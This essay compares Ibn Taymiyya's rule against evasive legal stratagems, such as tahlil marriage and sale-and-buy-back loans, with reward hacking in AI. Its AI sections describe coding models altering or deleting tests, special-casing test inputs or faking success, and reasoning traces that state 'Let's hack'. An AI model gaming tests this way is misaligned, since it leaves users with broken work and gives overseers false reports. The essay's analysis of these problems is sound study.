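# Does Ibn Taymiyya's Rule Against Evasive Transactions Apply to Reward Hacking by Learned Optimizers?

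## Legal stratagems, reward hacking and the question of intent

In Islamic law, a legal stratagem (*hila*, plural *hiyal*) is an outwardly lawful act used to reach a result the law forbids or to escape a duty it imposes. Some jurists also use the word for permitted ways out of a difficulty. The Damascus jurist Ibn Taymiyya (1263–1328) held that a transaction is void when its real aim is to get round the law. Reward hacking is a similar problem in artificial intelligence, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what its designers wanted that measure to reward. Whether Ibn Taymiyya's rule applies to reward hacking depends largely on whether anything in such a system has an aim, which researchers dispute.

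Under Islamic law, a man who has divorced his wife three times may not remarry her until she has married someone else and that marriage has ended. In a *tahlil* marriage, another man marries her and soon divorces her, only so that she may lawfully return to her first husband. A coding model, an AI system that writes and edits software, can evade a condition in a similar way. Asked to fix a faulty program that comes with automatic tests, the model rewrites the tests so that they accept anything. The tests then pass, but the fault remains. Both cases meet the stated condition without serving its purpose.

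These cases are hard because the same outward act can be innocent. A man who marries the divorced woman hoping to grow old with her, and whose marriage ends in divorce two years later, frees her to remarry her first husband just as effectively. A programmer who corrects a misprint in a test has also made the test pass by changing it. The difference is in what the person intended. To intend an outcome, in the sense that matters here, is to act in order to bring it about, as an end or as a means. Foreseeing it as a side effect is not enough. The hopeful husband may know that a divorce would free his wife to go back, without having married her for that purpose.

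Writers on AI have likened reward hacking to the use of legal loopholes. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) compares it to lying about a birthday to get free cake, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares it to corporate tax avoidance. These comparisons concern behaviour, while the jurists had a more developed argument about what should follow when evasion is the whole purpose of an act.

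### The jurists and their books

Ibn Taymiyya was born in Harran, in what is now southeastern Turkey. His family fled a Mongol incursion in 1269 and settled in Damascus, where he later succeeded his father as head of a religious college. He belonged to the Hanbali school, one of the four Sunni schools of law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ibn Taymiyya* describes a vast body of refutations and fatwas (legal opinions) and a career full of trials. One of his imprisonments, for five and a half months in 1318, was for his unorthodox opinions on divorce oaths. Such an oath ties a divorce to some event, so a man can lose his wife by breaking his word, and men could use stratagems to keep their wives or get them back. He died in prison ten years later. He attacks stratagems at length in his treatise against the *tahlil* marriage, *Iqamat al-dalil 'ala ibtal al-tahlil*.

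Ibn Taymiyya's pupil Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350) carried the argument further. He adopted his teacher's ideas selectively and reshaped them, as the introduction to Krawietz and Tamer's *Islamic Theology, Philosophy and Law* (2013) points out, correcting a long-held view of him as little more than a devoted follower. His treatment of stratagems may be an example. Sadique (2008), in *Early Juristic Approaches to the Application of Ḥiyal*, reads Ibn Taymiyya as rejecting them in general. Ibn al-Qayyim's *I'lam al-muwaqqi'in* condemns them just as strongly, with over a hundred examples, but also sets out a class of acceptable ones.

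The books the two men attacked go back to the Hanafi school of the late eighth century. Tradition credits an early collection to Muhammad al-Shaybani (d. 805), though Hanafis disagreed about this. Abu Sulayman al-Juzjani thought it improbable that al-Shaybani would have compiled a "Book of Stratagems" for the ignorant to misuse, while the commentator al-Sarakhsi accepted the attribution. The most famous work, by the ninth-century jurist al-Khassaf, is supposed to preserve parts of al-Shaybani's lost text. Critics later wrote books against stratagems. Ibn Batta (d. 997) wrote one against a device for evading a divorce oath, in which the couple dissolve the marriage by agreement and then remarry, and he also condemned all stratagems as fraud.

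The Hanafis could cite good precedent for their legal devices. They called them "exits" (*makharij*), a term used in the title of Horii's *Reconsideration of Legal Devices (Hiyal) in Islamic Jurisprudence* (2002). The Prophet disapproved of exchanging unequal amounts of two kinds of dates. He told people to sell the first kind for silver and buy the second with the proceeds, which replaced one forbidden exchange with two lawful sales. According to a report that Sadique cites, al-Shaybani approved of devices for avoiding something forbidden or reaching something lawful, but disapproved of those that annul another person's right or disguise a wrong. Al-Sarakhsi went further and said that all transactions are stratagems to some degree. He had a point, since people constantly choose one legal form over another for its consequences.

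Scholars also disagree about why the devices multiplied. Joseph Schacht, the twentieth-century historian who edited several of these texts, saw them as a compromise between an ideal law and commercial practice that could not follow it. Cattelan (2017), in *Between Theory(-ies) and Practice(-s)*, responds that the schools' differing theories of contract also shaped them. In the standard commercial example, the sale and buy-back (*'ina*), a lender sells a borrower cloth for 1,100 payable next year and immediately buys it back for 1,000 in cash. The borrower now has 1,000 and owes 1,100, which is a loan at interest, although a jurist who looks only at the form finds two sales.

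### How a coding model earns its reward

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine the model's policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an automatic check converts the result into a number called the reward, and a training procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights to make better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Gradient descent calculates which way a tiny change in each weight would move the score, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats this many times.

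Coding tasks are usually checked with a set of tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) describes how engineers commonly build such a task by taking real software as it stood before a repair, adding a description of the fault, and using tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls measures of this kind proxies. Passing the tests is a proxy for a working repair, which is what the engineers want, and user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation. Gui's list of known exploits, or single acts of reward hacking, includes altering or deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs and treats them specially, and making the program quit early with a signal of success.

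This running example uses invented numbers to show the incentive to alter tests. A model is trained to fix a program and earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. It may edit any file in the project, and nobody has told it to leave the tests alone. An honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time, and when it passes, the program is fixed. Altering the tests always produces a pass but never fixes the program. Before any training on this reward, the model alters the tests in 1% of its attempts.

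If *p* is the share of attempts in which the model alters the tests, its average reward is 0.4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 0.4 + 0.6*p*, and the share of programs it fixes is 0.4(1 − *p*). As *p* rises, the average reward therefore rises while the share of programs fixed falls.

| Attempts that alter the tests | Average reward | Programs fixed per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (before training) | 0.406 | 396 |
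| 50% | 0.70 | 200 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Before training, then, about 406 attempts in 1,000 pass, and only 10 of those are exploits. But each exploit receives the same reward as a legitimate pass, and, as Gui points out, training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but not the intent behind it just as it would reinforce a real solution. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it rise from about 41% to 100% and might be pleased with the result.

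The assumption about permission matters because the stratagems that divided the jurists use means that are lawful in themselves. If the developers had forbidden the model to touch the tests, altering them would be plain disobedience, and nobody would need a theory of hidden aims to object to it.

None of this shows how often real models behave this way. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models do it more. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat.

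### What could have the aim

The man who contracts the marriage is the obvious person to hold the intent, but the coding case has at least three candidates. Arguments about whether "the AI" meant to cheat often shift from one candidate to another.

The training procedure is one candidate for having the intent. In the running example, gradient descent would drive *p* up from 1% because doing so increases reward. But it only changes weights, and never works on a particular program or edits a test.

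Another candidate is a trained policy that reacts without planning. Rogero recalls an early system that steered a boat in a racing game and went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. The system could have done this without representing the race or its purpose. A coding model might likewise alter tests out of a habit triggered by certain files and error messages. Gui takes a similar view of the coding models in *Coding or Cheating?*, arguing that their hunting for leaked answers is a shortcut learned in training and not a sign of intelligence.

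A reasoning model writes a text, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. OpenAI found explicit statements of the exploit in some of these texts ("Let's hack"). This looks much more like a man telling a friend why he is getting married. The strength of the resemblance depends on faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what actually caused the answer or action.

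The developers are not on this list. They wanted a repaired program, and the exploit defeats that purpose, so in this comparison they are closer to the lawgiver.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. A bottle cap, the paper's example, keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not search. Gradient descent searches through possible settings of a model's weights. A learned optimizer is a trained model that also searches, among options for one that serves some goal, and that goal need not match the reward used in training. According to the paper, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so outward behaviour cannot settle the question. A written plan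 cannot settle it either, because a model could search without writing anything about it, or write out a plan that plays no part in what it then does.

### Counting, blaming and predicting

Asking whether an actor intended a result can be a way of asking whether the result should count, whether the actor is to blame, or what the actor will do next. These questions can have different answers, and the jurists had already distinguished the first two.

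Following the fifteenth-century scholar Ibn Hajar al-'Asqalani, Sadique roughly divides opinion on stratagems that use a lawful means for an unlawful end. Hanafi jurists tended to treat the transaction as valid and acceptable, while the early Maliki and Hanbali jurists treated it as void. Al-Shafi'i, founder of the Shafi'i school, treated the contract as valid on its face but held that anyone who used it deceitfully sinned. On this view, a court can uphold the *tahlil* marriage, but the husband answers for it in the hereafter. Ibn al-Qayyim disagreed that the contract was valid but defended al-Shafi'i against the charge of condoning fraud. He observed that a judge who relies on witnesses of apparently good character has not approved of their perjury if they turn out to have lied.

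An automatic test suite is in much the same position as that judge. Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Verification Horizon* that tests can verify whether a repair passes, but not whether the model produced it by legitimate engineering. A developer who later learns that the model altered the tests can void the pass without deciding whether the model deserves blame, or whether blaming a model even makes sense. Islamic law can also act without a finding of intent, by blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i*), which is forbidding an act because it tends to lead to a forbidden result, whatever the actor intends. Where intent does matter, a judge has to infer it, and may use a circumstantial sign (*qarina*), a fact about the situation that points to what a party meant or did.

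Predicting when models will exploit a reward is a separate question, and often the pressing one for AI developers. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses theories from criminology to make such predictions, but states that this does not make machines offenders. The worry is partly that the behaviour spreads, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards open to gaming can reinforce misbehaviour that carries over into deployment, including sabotage of code and of oversight.

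Here the choice among the candidates has practical consequences even if nobody cares about blame. Suppose the developers in the running example make the test files read-only. A policy whose only way of cheating is to edit those files goes back to honest attempts and passes 40% of the time, but a model whose goal was the pass itself may look for another way to get it.

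## Why Ibn Taymiyya held that an evasive transaction is void

Ibn Taymiyya's treatise against the *tahlil* marriage also appears as *Bayan al-dalil 'ala butlan al-tahlil*, roughly "An explanation of the proof that *tahlil* is void". He thought the marriage and the commercial devices were void for the same reason. In each, someone takes a form that the law provides for one purpose and uses it to get something the law withholds.

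### A marriage made to end

In Islamic law a man may divorce his wife and take her back twice. After a third divorce, verse 2:230 of the Qur'an bars him from remarrying her until she has married another man. The four Sunni schools also require that she and her new husband sleep together. They take this from a hadith, a report of something the Prophet said or did, about a woman who wanted to leave an unconsummated second marriage and go back to her first husband, Rifa'a. The Prophet told her she could not do so until the second marriage was consummated. A woman must also complete a waiting period after the second marriage ends before she can remarry her first husband.

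Ibn Taymiyya understood the bar on remarrying a wife after a third divorce as a restraint on the first husband. A man who knows that he may lose his wife for good if he divorces her a third time has a reason to keep his temper. The restraint works only because he cannot arrange for her to come back. She first has to marry a man who wants her and who may well keep her. If the first husband can hire a man to marry her for one night, a third divorce means only a fee and some embarrassment.

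The treatise opens with the ways such a marriage can come about. The parties may write the coming divorce into the contract, agree on it beforehand, or leave it unsaid because the courtship, the dower and the people involved make it obvious. Or the second husband may plan the divorce without telling the woman, her guardian or perhaps even the first husband. He may think he is doing a good deed for a couple whose divorce has hurt them and their children. Ibn Taymiyya held the marriage void in all these cases, so it does not free the woman to return to her first husband. If the second husband grows fond of her and wants to keep her, he has to marry her again, because the earlier contract never made him her husband.

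Only the second husband's intention counts here. Ahmad ibn Hanbal (d. 855), whose followers formed the Hanbali school, gave no weight to the woman's. He cited the case of Rifa'a's former wife, who plainly hoped to return to Rifa'a, though the Prophet did not treat her second marriage as void on that account. Some earlier authorities, including al-Hasan al-Basri, were stricter and thought the marriage invalid if any of the three people involved intended *tahlil*. Ahmad's view reflects the fact that the husband pronounces the divorce, so the woman's hope alone cannot make the marriage a means of returning to her first husband.

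Ibn al-Qayyim returned to the subject in *Ighathat al-lahfan*, a book about the snares of the devil. Its editor, Muhammad 'Uzayr Shams, notes in his introduction that the chapters on *tahlil* and on stratagems draw mostly on Ibn Taymiyya's treatise, so the pupil's agreement adds little independent support. The chapter on *tahlil* is followed directly by a long discussion of men who pronounce three divorces at once. Ibn al-Qayyim counted these as a single divorce, against the great majority of scholars, and went to prison over it. If he was right, many couples looking for a *tahlil* husband did not need one.

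### Cloth sold for 120 and bought back for 100

The same pattern appears in trade with the sale and buy-back (*'ina*), a loan disguised as two sales. A merchant sells a customer cloth for 120 dirhams due in a year and immediately buys it back for 100 in cash.

| Stage | Who has the cloth | Customer's cash from the deal | Customer owes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Merchant | 0 | 0 |
| After the credit sale | Customer | 0 | 120 |
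| After the buy-back | Merchant | 100 | 120 |

The customer is in effect paying 20% interest. Yet most jurists allow a merchant to charge more on credit than for cash, so a tailor who wants to make coats may agree to pay 120 next year for cloth that would sell for 100 today. He takes on the same debt at the same price as the other customer, and differs only in wanting the cloth.

Ibn Taymiyya cited the Companions, the Muslims who had known the Prophet, against such sales. Ibn 'Abbas, the Prophet's cousin, described a sale of this kind as dirhams for dirhams with a piece of silk in between. In another report, a woman tells the Prophet's widow 'A'isha that she sold a slave to the Companion Zayd ibn Arqam for 800 dirhams on credit and bought him back for 600 in cash. 'A'isha answers that Zayd has undone the merit of fighting beside the Prophet unless he repents. Ibn Taymiyya reasoned that she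 would not have said something so severe based only on her own opinion. Al-Shafi'i doubted that the report was authentic. He added that if it was, 'A'isha may have been objecting to a vague payment date, and that Zayd, also a Companion, evidently thought the deal lawful.

In a three-party version, the customer takes the cloth to the market and sells it to a stranger for cash. Many jurists found this acceptable because the cloth really does change hands. Ibn al-Qayyim recalls in *I'lam al-muwaqqi'in* that he was present several times when people pressed Ibn Taymiyya about it, and that Ibn Taymiyya would not give way. He said that the reason for forbidding interest applied fully here, with the added cost of buying goods and selling them at a loss. If the stranger pays only 95 dirhams, for example, the customer will pay 25 for the use of 95, about 26%, which is more than the forbidden loan would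 have cost.

### Why the intention should count

The best-known text in the dispute is the hadith that actions are by intentions, and that each person has what he intended. The commentator Ibn al-Munir ranked it among the strongest proofs against stratagems. But Sadique points out that both sides cite it. A jurist who approves of a stratagem can point to its decent motive, such as saving someone from injustice. An opponent of Ibn Taymiyya can also say that the hadith concerns what God rewards and punishes, not whether a sale is valid. Ibn Taymiyya therefore needed to show that intention alters a transaction's legal effect as well as its merit.

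Ibn al-Qayyim, developing his teacher's argument, gives the example of a man who hands over a dirham today and receives a dirham next month. If he is lending, he has done a good deed, but if he is selling one dirham for another, the exchange is forbidden and void, because the law requires money traded for money to change hands on the spot. The same coins move on the same days in both cases, though a formalist can answer that one man said "I lend" and the other said "I sell". Another standard example is harder for the formalist to explain. An agent asked to buy goods may buy them for his employer or for himself, and he may say exactly the same thing to the seller either way, so who owns the goods can depend on what he intended.

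Sometimes a motive is part of the legal rule. The Prophet told owners of livestock not to combine separate herds, or divide combined ones, for fear of the alms tax. On the usual reading, three herders with 40 sheep each owe one sheep apiece, but only one in total if they combine their herds. They may combine them to share a pasture, but not to lower their tax. Ibn Taymiyya took this as direct evidence that an otherwise permitted act becomes an offence when done to escape a duty.

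His most ambitious argument is that words make a contract only when they express a will to make it. Someone who recites the marriage formula to teach a class, for example, has not married anyone. Willing a marriage means willing at least some of its purposes, such as companionship, children, and a household. The *tahlil* husband wants none of these. He wants the marriage to end so that the woman can remarry her former husband. He has therefore said the words of marriage without willing a marriage, and the contract is void.

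A serious objection comes from another hadith, under which marriage, divorce and taking back a wife count as earnest even when done in jest. A man who marries as a joke is therefore married, though he no more intended to set up a household than the *tahlil* husband did, so lack of intent alone cannot void a marriage. Ibn Taymiyya replied that the joker means to say the words and has no purpose opposed to marriage, so the legal consequences follow whether he likes them or not. The *tahlil* husband does have such a purpose. Both rulings also deny the man what he wanted, since the joker wanted his words to have no effect and the *tahlil* husband wanted them to have one.

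The reply seems right, but it changes the argument. Ibn Taymiyya can no longer say that a contract fails simply because a person does not want what it is for. The person must be trying to bring about something incompatible with the contract's purpose. This stricter test would not void the marriage of a bored or indifferent bridegroom, or presumably a contract that a merchant signs without caring what is in it.

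Reports from the Companions about *tahlil* also support Ibn Taymiyya's position. *The Marriage with the Intention of Divorce* (2007), a modern study in Arabic, relates that someone asked about a man who had divorced his wife three times. His brother then married her to make her lawful for him again, without any arrangement between them. Asked whether she could return to her first husband, the caliph 'Umar said no, unless it was a marriage of desire, and added that in the Prophet's time "we" counted what the brother did as fornication. The book's main text credits 'Umar with this answer, but the source in its footnote credits his son Ibn 'Umar. The hadith scholar al-Hakim judged the report sound. It strongly supports Ibn Taymiyya's position because it condemns the marriage even though the brother had made no agreement with anyone.

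The word "fornication" implies that the marriage is void. If it were valid but sinful, the couple would have done wrong in marrying, but would not be committing fornication by sleeping together. In another report, Ibn 'Umar says that the two remain adulterers even if they stay together for twenty years, if God knows that the man meant to make her lawful for her first husband. 'Umar reportedly threatened to stone anyone who took part in *tahlil*. Ibn Taymiyya treated these and similar reports as showing agreement among the Companions. That may be too strong, since people also use such language to frighten others away from things that are merely wrong, and the reports do not show that 'Umar stoned anyone for it.

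The Prophet's curse on the *tahlil* husband and on the man he acts for shows that the arrangement is sinful, but not that it is void, because a sinful contract may still be binding. Several early critics, including al-Bukhari, the compiler of the most respected hadith collection, also rejected the chain of transmission for one version of the curse, which compares the husband to a borrowed billy goat. Other versions have better support, and al-Tirmidhi accepted one from the Companion Ibn Mas'ud.

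Ibn Taymiyya was a Hanbali, and the Hanbali school generally held that a transaction the law forbids has no legal effect. For example, the Qur'an forbids sales during the call to Friday prayer. Hanbalis treat such a sale as void, while Hanafis and Shafi'is hold that the seller has sinned but the buyer owns the goods. Ibn Taymiyya added that it would be odd for the lawgiver to forbid a device and then grant what the device was meant to obtain. He could point to the rule that a murderer does not inherit from his victim.

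### The case for words and form

Al-Shafi'i held in *al-Umm* that a deceitful contract could be sinful and still valid. He would not void a contract on suspicion, or because people commonly used contracts of that kind in bad faith. A man who buys a sword intending to murder someone with it still owns the sword. Al-Shafi'i held that a stipulation of *tahlil* in a marriage contract invalidates it, but that a private plan for *tahlil* does not, because the plan is only something the man has said to himself, and God does not hold people to that.

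He had strong precedents from the Prophet, who knew by revelation that certain men in Medina only pretended to be Muslims, yet let them marry, inherit and own property as Muslims because they professed to be. The Prophet also told litigants that he was only human, that one of them might argue better than the other, and that he judged by what he heard. A judge without revelation is less able than the Prophet to tell whether people mean what they say.

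There are also practical reasons not to let a secret purpose void a contract. A buyer of cloth needs to know that it is his before he cuts it up. If a seller's secret purpose could void the sale, he could invent one later because the price had risen. A wife has even more at stake. Under such a rule, she could live with a man for years, bear his children and expect to inherit from him, then learn that their marriage was never valid because of what he was thinking on their wedding day.

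The Hanafis disagreed among themselves about *tahlil*, at least where the contract stated the plan. According to al-Marghinani's standard manual *al-Hidaya*, Abu Hanifa (d. 767), the school's founder, considered the marriage blameworthy but valid, and held that it freed the woman to return to her first husband. His pupil Abu Yusuf thought that it amounted to a temporary marriage, which is invalid and so could not free her to return. Al-Shaybani held that the marriage is valid but that the woman still may not return through it. He reasoned that the man has tried to hurry something the law had delayed and is therefore denied it, just as an heir who kills for his inheritance is denied the inheritance. This compromise is attractive because it leaves the wife with a husband and takes away only the benefit of the trick.

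Those who thought the marriage effective also argued from the wording of the curse. The Prophet called the second husband a *muhallil*, one who makes lawful, and a void marriage could hardly make the woman lawful to her first husband. Ibn Taymiyya replied that the word describes what the man is trying to do. The Qur'an likewise refers to people who "make lawful" what God has forbidden, and nobody concludes that they succeed.

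A better precedent for the defenders was a story about a poor man whose clothes had two patches. A family hired him to marry a divorced woman for one night. In the morning he refused to divorce her, and the caliph 'Umar told him to keep his wife. If the marriage had been void, 'Umar should have separated them. Ibn Taymiyya objected to the story's transmission through Ibn Sirin, who was born about ten years after 'Umar's death. The earlier Hanbali scholar Ibn Qudama (d. 1223) suggested that the man may have accepted the family's proposal only outwardly and married the woman because he wanted her. The marriage would then be valid despite the prior agreement, because he did not share its aim.

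### Words, terms and private aims

A well-known maxim, quoted in full in *Fiqh Principles*, is that purposes and meanings count in contracts, and words and forms do not. According to *Al-Wajeez fi Iydah Qawaid al-Fiqh al-Kulliyah*, a modern handbook of legal maxims, the Hanafis and Malikis state this as settled, while the Shafi'is and Hanbalis phrase it as a matter on which their own jurists differ. The Hanafis therefore affirm the maxim more firmly than the Hanbalis do, even though the Hanafis let an unspoken *tahlil* stand and the Hanbalis void it, so the dispute is not simply between schools that care about form and schools that care about intention.

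The puzzle largely goes away because the Hanafis took a contract's purpose to be the bargain that anyone who hears its terms can work out. They treated a "gift" made on condition of a payment in return as a sale, whatever the parties called it. A man's private reason for marrying is not among the terms, so Hanafi jurists could apply the maxim broadly and still refuse to ask what the *tahlil* husband had in mind.

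In the cloth example, Hanafi jurists generally reject the repurchase at 100 dirhams because they hold that a seller who has not yet received the price may not buy the goods back for less. They base this on the structure of the two sales and the report about 'A'isha, without asking whether the customer ever wanted cloth. Al-Shafi'i allowed both sales. The Hanafis therefore agree with Ibn Taymiyya on the outcome of *'ina*, and their disagreement with him over hidden aims becomes apparent only in cases where the terms look innocent.

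Defenders of stratagems also had scriptural support, which Sadique collects. The prophet Ayyub (Job) swore to give his wife a hundred blows, and God told him to strike her once with a bundle of twigs. The Prophet Muhammad ordered a similar single stroke, with a palm frond of a hundred strands, for a bedridden man guilty of fornication. Ibn al-Qayyim answered that Ayyub's law offered no way to atone for a broken oath and that his wife had done nothing to deserve a beating. On this account, God relaxed the penalty as a mercy, and nobody used one of God's rules to defeat another.

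The Prophet's advice to sell poor dates for silver and buy good ones with the silver is harder for Ibn Taymiyya to explain. As Sadique observes, the owner wants neither sale for its own sake and makes both only to avoid a forbidden exchange. So using a contract merely as a step towards something else cannot be what voids it. Ibn Taymiyya answered that these are real sales, because the man wants to be rid of the poor dates, he wants the good ones, and the Prophet did not tell him to arrange a sham with a single trader. He ends up with dates bought at a market price, which the law allows, whereas the customer who sells back the cloth ends up with a debt at interest.

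A jurist therefore has to identify the result a law is meant to prevent before he can call a transaction evasive. The Prophet's advice evades the rule about dates if that rule exists to stop all unequal exchange, but serves its purpose if the rule exists to stop people from bartering without a price to guide them. Ibn Taymiyya was confident about the purposes of the laws on interest and divorce, but his method is less reliable where a law's purpose is in doubt. A jurist who judges transactions by their outward form has less need to settle that purpose.

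### A husband who plans to leave

Suppose a traveller will spend a year in a foreign city. He marries a local woman under an ordinary contract with no stated time limit, but privately intends to divorce her when he goes home. He too has said the words of marriage while planning to end it. If that were enough to void a marriage, his would also be void.

Al-Laham (2022), in *Marriage with the Intention of Divorce*, reports that most jurists consider a marriage valid even if the husband marries intending to divorce, while a few consider it void. Al-Laham sides with the few because the husband's plan defeats the permanence that marriage is supposed to have. The question matters today because students and other expatriates now make such marriages. Al-Awza'i, an early Syrian jurist, had already classed them with temporary marriage (*mut'a*), which Sunni law forbids and in which the contract sets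 an end date.

Ibn Taymiyya was asked about a man who travelled from place to place and feared falling into sin. He answered that the man could marry if he set no term and remained free to keep his wife or divorce her. If the man firmly intended to divorce her at the end of his stay, that was disliked, and scholars disagreed about whether the marriage was valid. In another fatwa, Ibn Taymiyya wrote more definitely that this is not a temporary marriage and is not forbidden, because the man, unlike the *tahlil* husband, seeks and wants marriage. The man merely does not want it to last, which the law does not require, and he may still change his mind.

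The traveller's marriage differs from *tahlil* because of what each husband wants while he is married. The traveller wants a wife, even if only for a year, and the contract exists partly to provide that. The *tahlil* husband would have no interest in the contract if it did not lift a bar on someone else's remarriage. The possibility that the traveller will change his mind cannot explain the difference, because a *tahlil* husband may also change his mind, and Ibn Taymiyya says that he must then marry the woman again.

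Al-Laham's objection still has some force. If permanence is among the purposes of marriage, the traveller's plan conflicts with it, and it is not obvious why this conflict should matter less than conflict with the other purposes. Ibn Taymiyya can reply that the law gives husbands the power to divorce, so lasting until death cannot be legally essential to marriage. That seems a fair answer about validity. But the woman may have agreed to the marriage because she believed it would last, so she has a complaint about deception whether or not the contract is valid.

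### What the rule requires

The rule applies only if someone aims at a result that the law forbids, or at escape from a duty that it imposes. Foreseeing the result, as the traveller may if his wife has a previous husband, is not enough.

The person also has to use an outwardly lawful form as the means. Sadique sorts stratagems into four classes by whether the means and the end are each lawful, and jurists disagree only about the class that uses a permitted means to reach a forbidden end. If the means is itself forbidden, as when a man forges a certificate of divorce, the ordinary law against forgery applies.

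Ibn Taymiyya holds that the husband's aim voids the marriage even if nobody can prove it. He declares the marriage void where the husband has told neither the woman nor her guardian of his aim, and the first husband may know nothing about it, so nobody could testify to it. Ibn 'Umar's saying about the twenty years likewise makes the marriage depend on what God knows and does not mention proof. A court cannot act on an aim that nobody can establish, but a confession or a circumstantial sign (*qarina*) only lets a judge discover that the marriage is already void.

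Ibn Taymiyya could answer al-Shafi'i's precedents in the same way. He could agree that the Prophet treated the pretended Muslims of Medina according to what they professed, and that a judge without evidence has to do the same. But their profession did not make them believers, and the Qur'an assigns hypocrites to the lowest depth of the fire. Similarly, a judge may in good faith uphold a *tahlil* marriage that is void. The husband knows why he married, so he is obliged to leave the woman or marry her properly.

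Islamic law had accepted this kind of hidden invalidity in other cases. If a woman unknowingly marries a man who was nursed by the same wet nurse as she was, the marriage is void from the start, although neither of them has sinned. The innocent wife in an unspoken *tahlil* is in a similar position. But this comparison does not remove al-Shafi'i's worry about her, because a wet nurse can come forward years later and say what happened, while only the husband can report what he was thinking, and he may have reasons to lie. Ibn Taymiyya accepted this drawback, which his opponents thought too serious.

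Finally, there must be a will that can hold such an aim and choose the form of the transaction to serve it, and the aim and the choice must belong to the same party. A wife's hope of returning to her first husband does not void her marriage to a second man who wants to keep her. Nor does the first husband's hope, however strong, if the second husband neither knows nor cares about it. The same requirement matters for reward hacking, where the training procedure raises the reward and the trained model alters the tests. Finding something like an aim in the training procedure and the suspicious act in the model would not be enough.

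## How jurists proved a hidden aim, and which words they did not count

A judge who suspects a *tahlil* marriage cannot separate the couple without evidence. That evidence may be the husband's admission of his aim or an understanding he reached with someone beforehand. Otherwise the judge has to rely on local custom and circumstantial signs. Yahia (2006), reviewing Paul Powers's *Intent in Islamic Law*, notes that jurists disagreed about which outward facts reveal a concealed intention.

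### Admissions and prior understandings

Suppose a man tells his friends, a month after his wedding, that he married his wife only so that she could return to her first husband. People seldom invent facts that harm their own interests, so an admission (*iqrar*) is strong evidence. But this husband may want to leave his wife without paying her. Islamic law deals with that risk by making an admission bind only the person who makes it. He cannot insist on keeping a wife he says he never validly married, but his word alone does not release him from paying her dower. This rule partly addresses al-Shafi'i's worry about the innocent wife, though she still loses her husband.

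A judge may also disregard an admission if he can see another reason for it. In *al-Turuq al-hukmiyya*, his book on how judges and governors should establish facts, Ibn al-Qayyim takes an example from a hadith about Solomon. A wolf had carried off one of two babies, and both mothers claimed the survivor. When Solomon called for a knife to cut the child in two, the younger woman said the child was the other woman's. Solomon gave the child to the younger woman despite her admission, because her pity showed that she was the mother.

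An understanding reached before the contract is harder to hide than a private motive, since at least two people know about it. In the standard example, a landowner who fears that a governor will seize his orchard agrees with a friend, before witnesses, to stage a sham sale. The next day they exchange the words of sale without mentioning the agreement. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama held this sale void, as did Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani. Ibn Qudama reports that Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i held it valid because the contract itself contained nothing objectionable. Ibn Taymiyya, like Ibn Qudama, counted prior agreements, so he treated a buy-back settled beforehand as part of the deal even if neither party mentioned it during the sale.

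### Custom and circumstance

Sometimes the parties don't need to reach an understanding, because everyone already knows what is going on. A guest drinks from his host's jug without asking, and a householder accepts a present that a neighbour's small child brings to the door. Ibn al-Qayyim pointed out that jurists of every school accept such conduct without demanding witnesses.

Custom can reveal an evasive aim in the same way. If a shopkeeper is known for selling cloth on credit only to people who will sell it straight back, his next customer probably plans to do the same. Maliki jurists went further and voided certain resales, whatever the particular traders intended, because people so often used such sales to disguise interest. Al-Shafi'i refused to take this step. The Maliki argument is also of a different kind, because a common practice makes an aim likely without showing that a given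 trader shared it.

The terms of a deal can be more revealing. A merchant might lend a customer 1,000 dirhams without interest and, at the same meeting, sell him a handkerchief worth 5 dirhams for 205, with everything due in a year. The customer would then owe 1,205 for 1,000 in cash and a handkerchief. Nobody who only wanted a handkerchief would agree to this, and the extra 200 looks very much like 20% interest. The high price alone would be weaker evidence, because a buyer may not know the market or may overpay to help a seller too proud to take charity. Neither explanation fits a man who is borrowing from the seller.

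In one well-known case, the timing of an act was enough to establish a hidden aim. 'Abd al-Rahman ibn 'Awf, a wealthy Companion, irrevocably divorced his wife Tumadir during his last illness. A divorced woman does not ordinarily inherit, but the caliph 'Uthman gave her a share of the estate. Hanafi jurists followed this ruling when the husband dies during the wife's waiting period. Al-Marghinani's *al-Hidaya* explains that the husband meant to destroy her right, so the law defeats his purpose. The Hanafis presumed this motive without requiring proof that the particular husband was thinking about his estate, although they would not look into the unspoken motives of a *tahlil* husband. Al-Shafi'i, in his later opinion, held that the divorce ended her right to inherit.

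Criminal courts also had to infer intention from outward facts. According to Yahia's summary of Powers, jurists considered intent crucial to defining an offence, but established it from the means used, the context and the prevailing norms of interpretation. For example, a judge would be unlikely to believe that a man who ran another through with a sword only meant to frighten him.

### How far Ibn al-Qayyim took signs

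Most jurists reserved the word *bayyina*, or proof, for witness testimony, but Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim applied it to anything that makes the truth plain. Ibn al-Qayyim argued that the Qur'an uses the word for arguments and evidence in general and never specifically for a pair of witnesses. He also cited the Qur'anic story of Joseph, whose master's wife accused him of assaulting her. Joseph's shirt was torn from behind, which showed that he had been running away.

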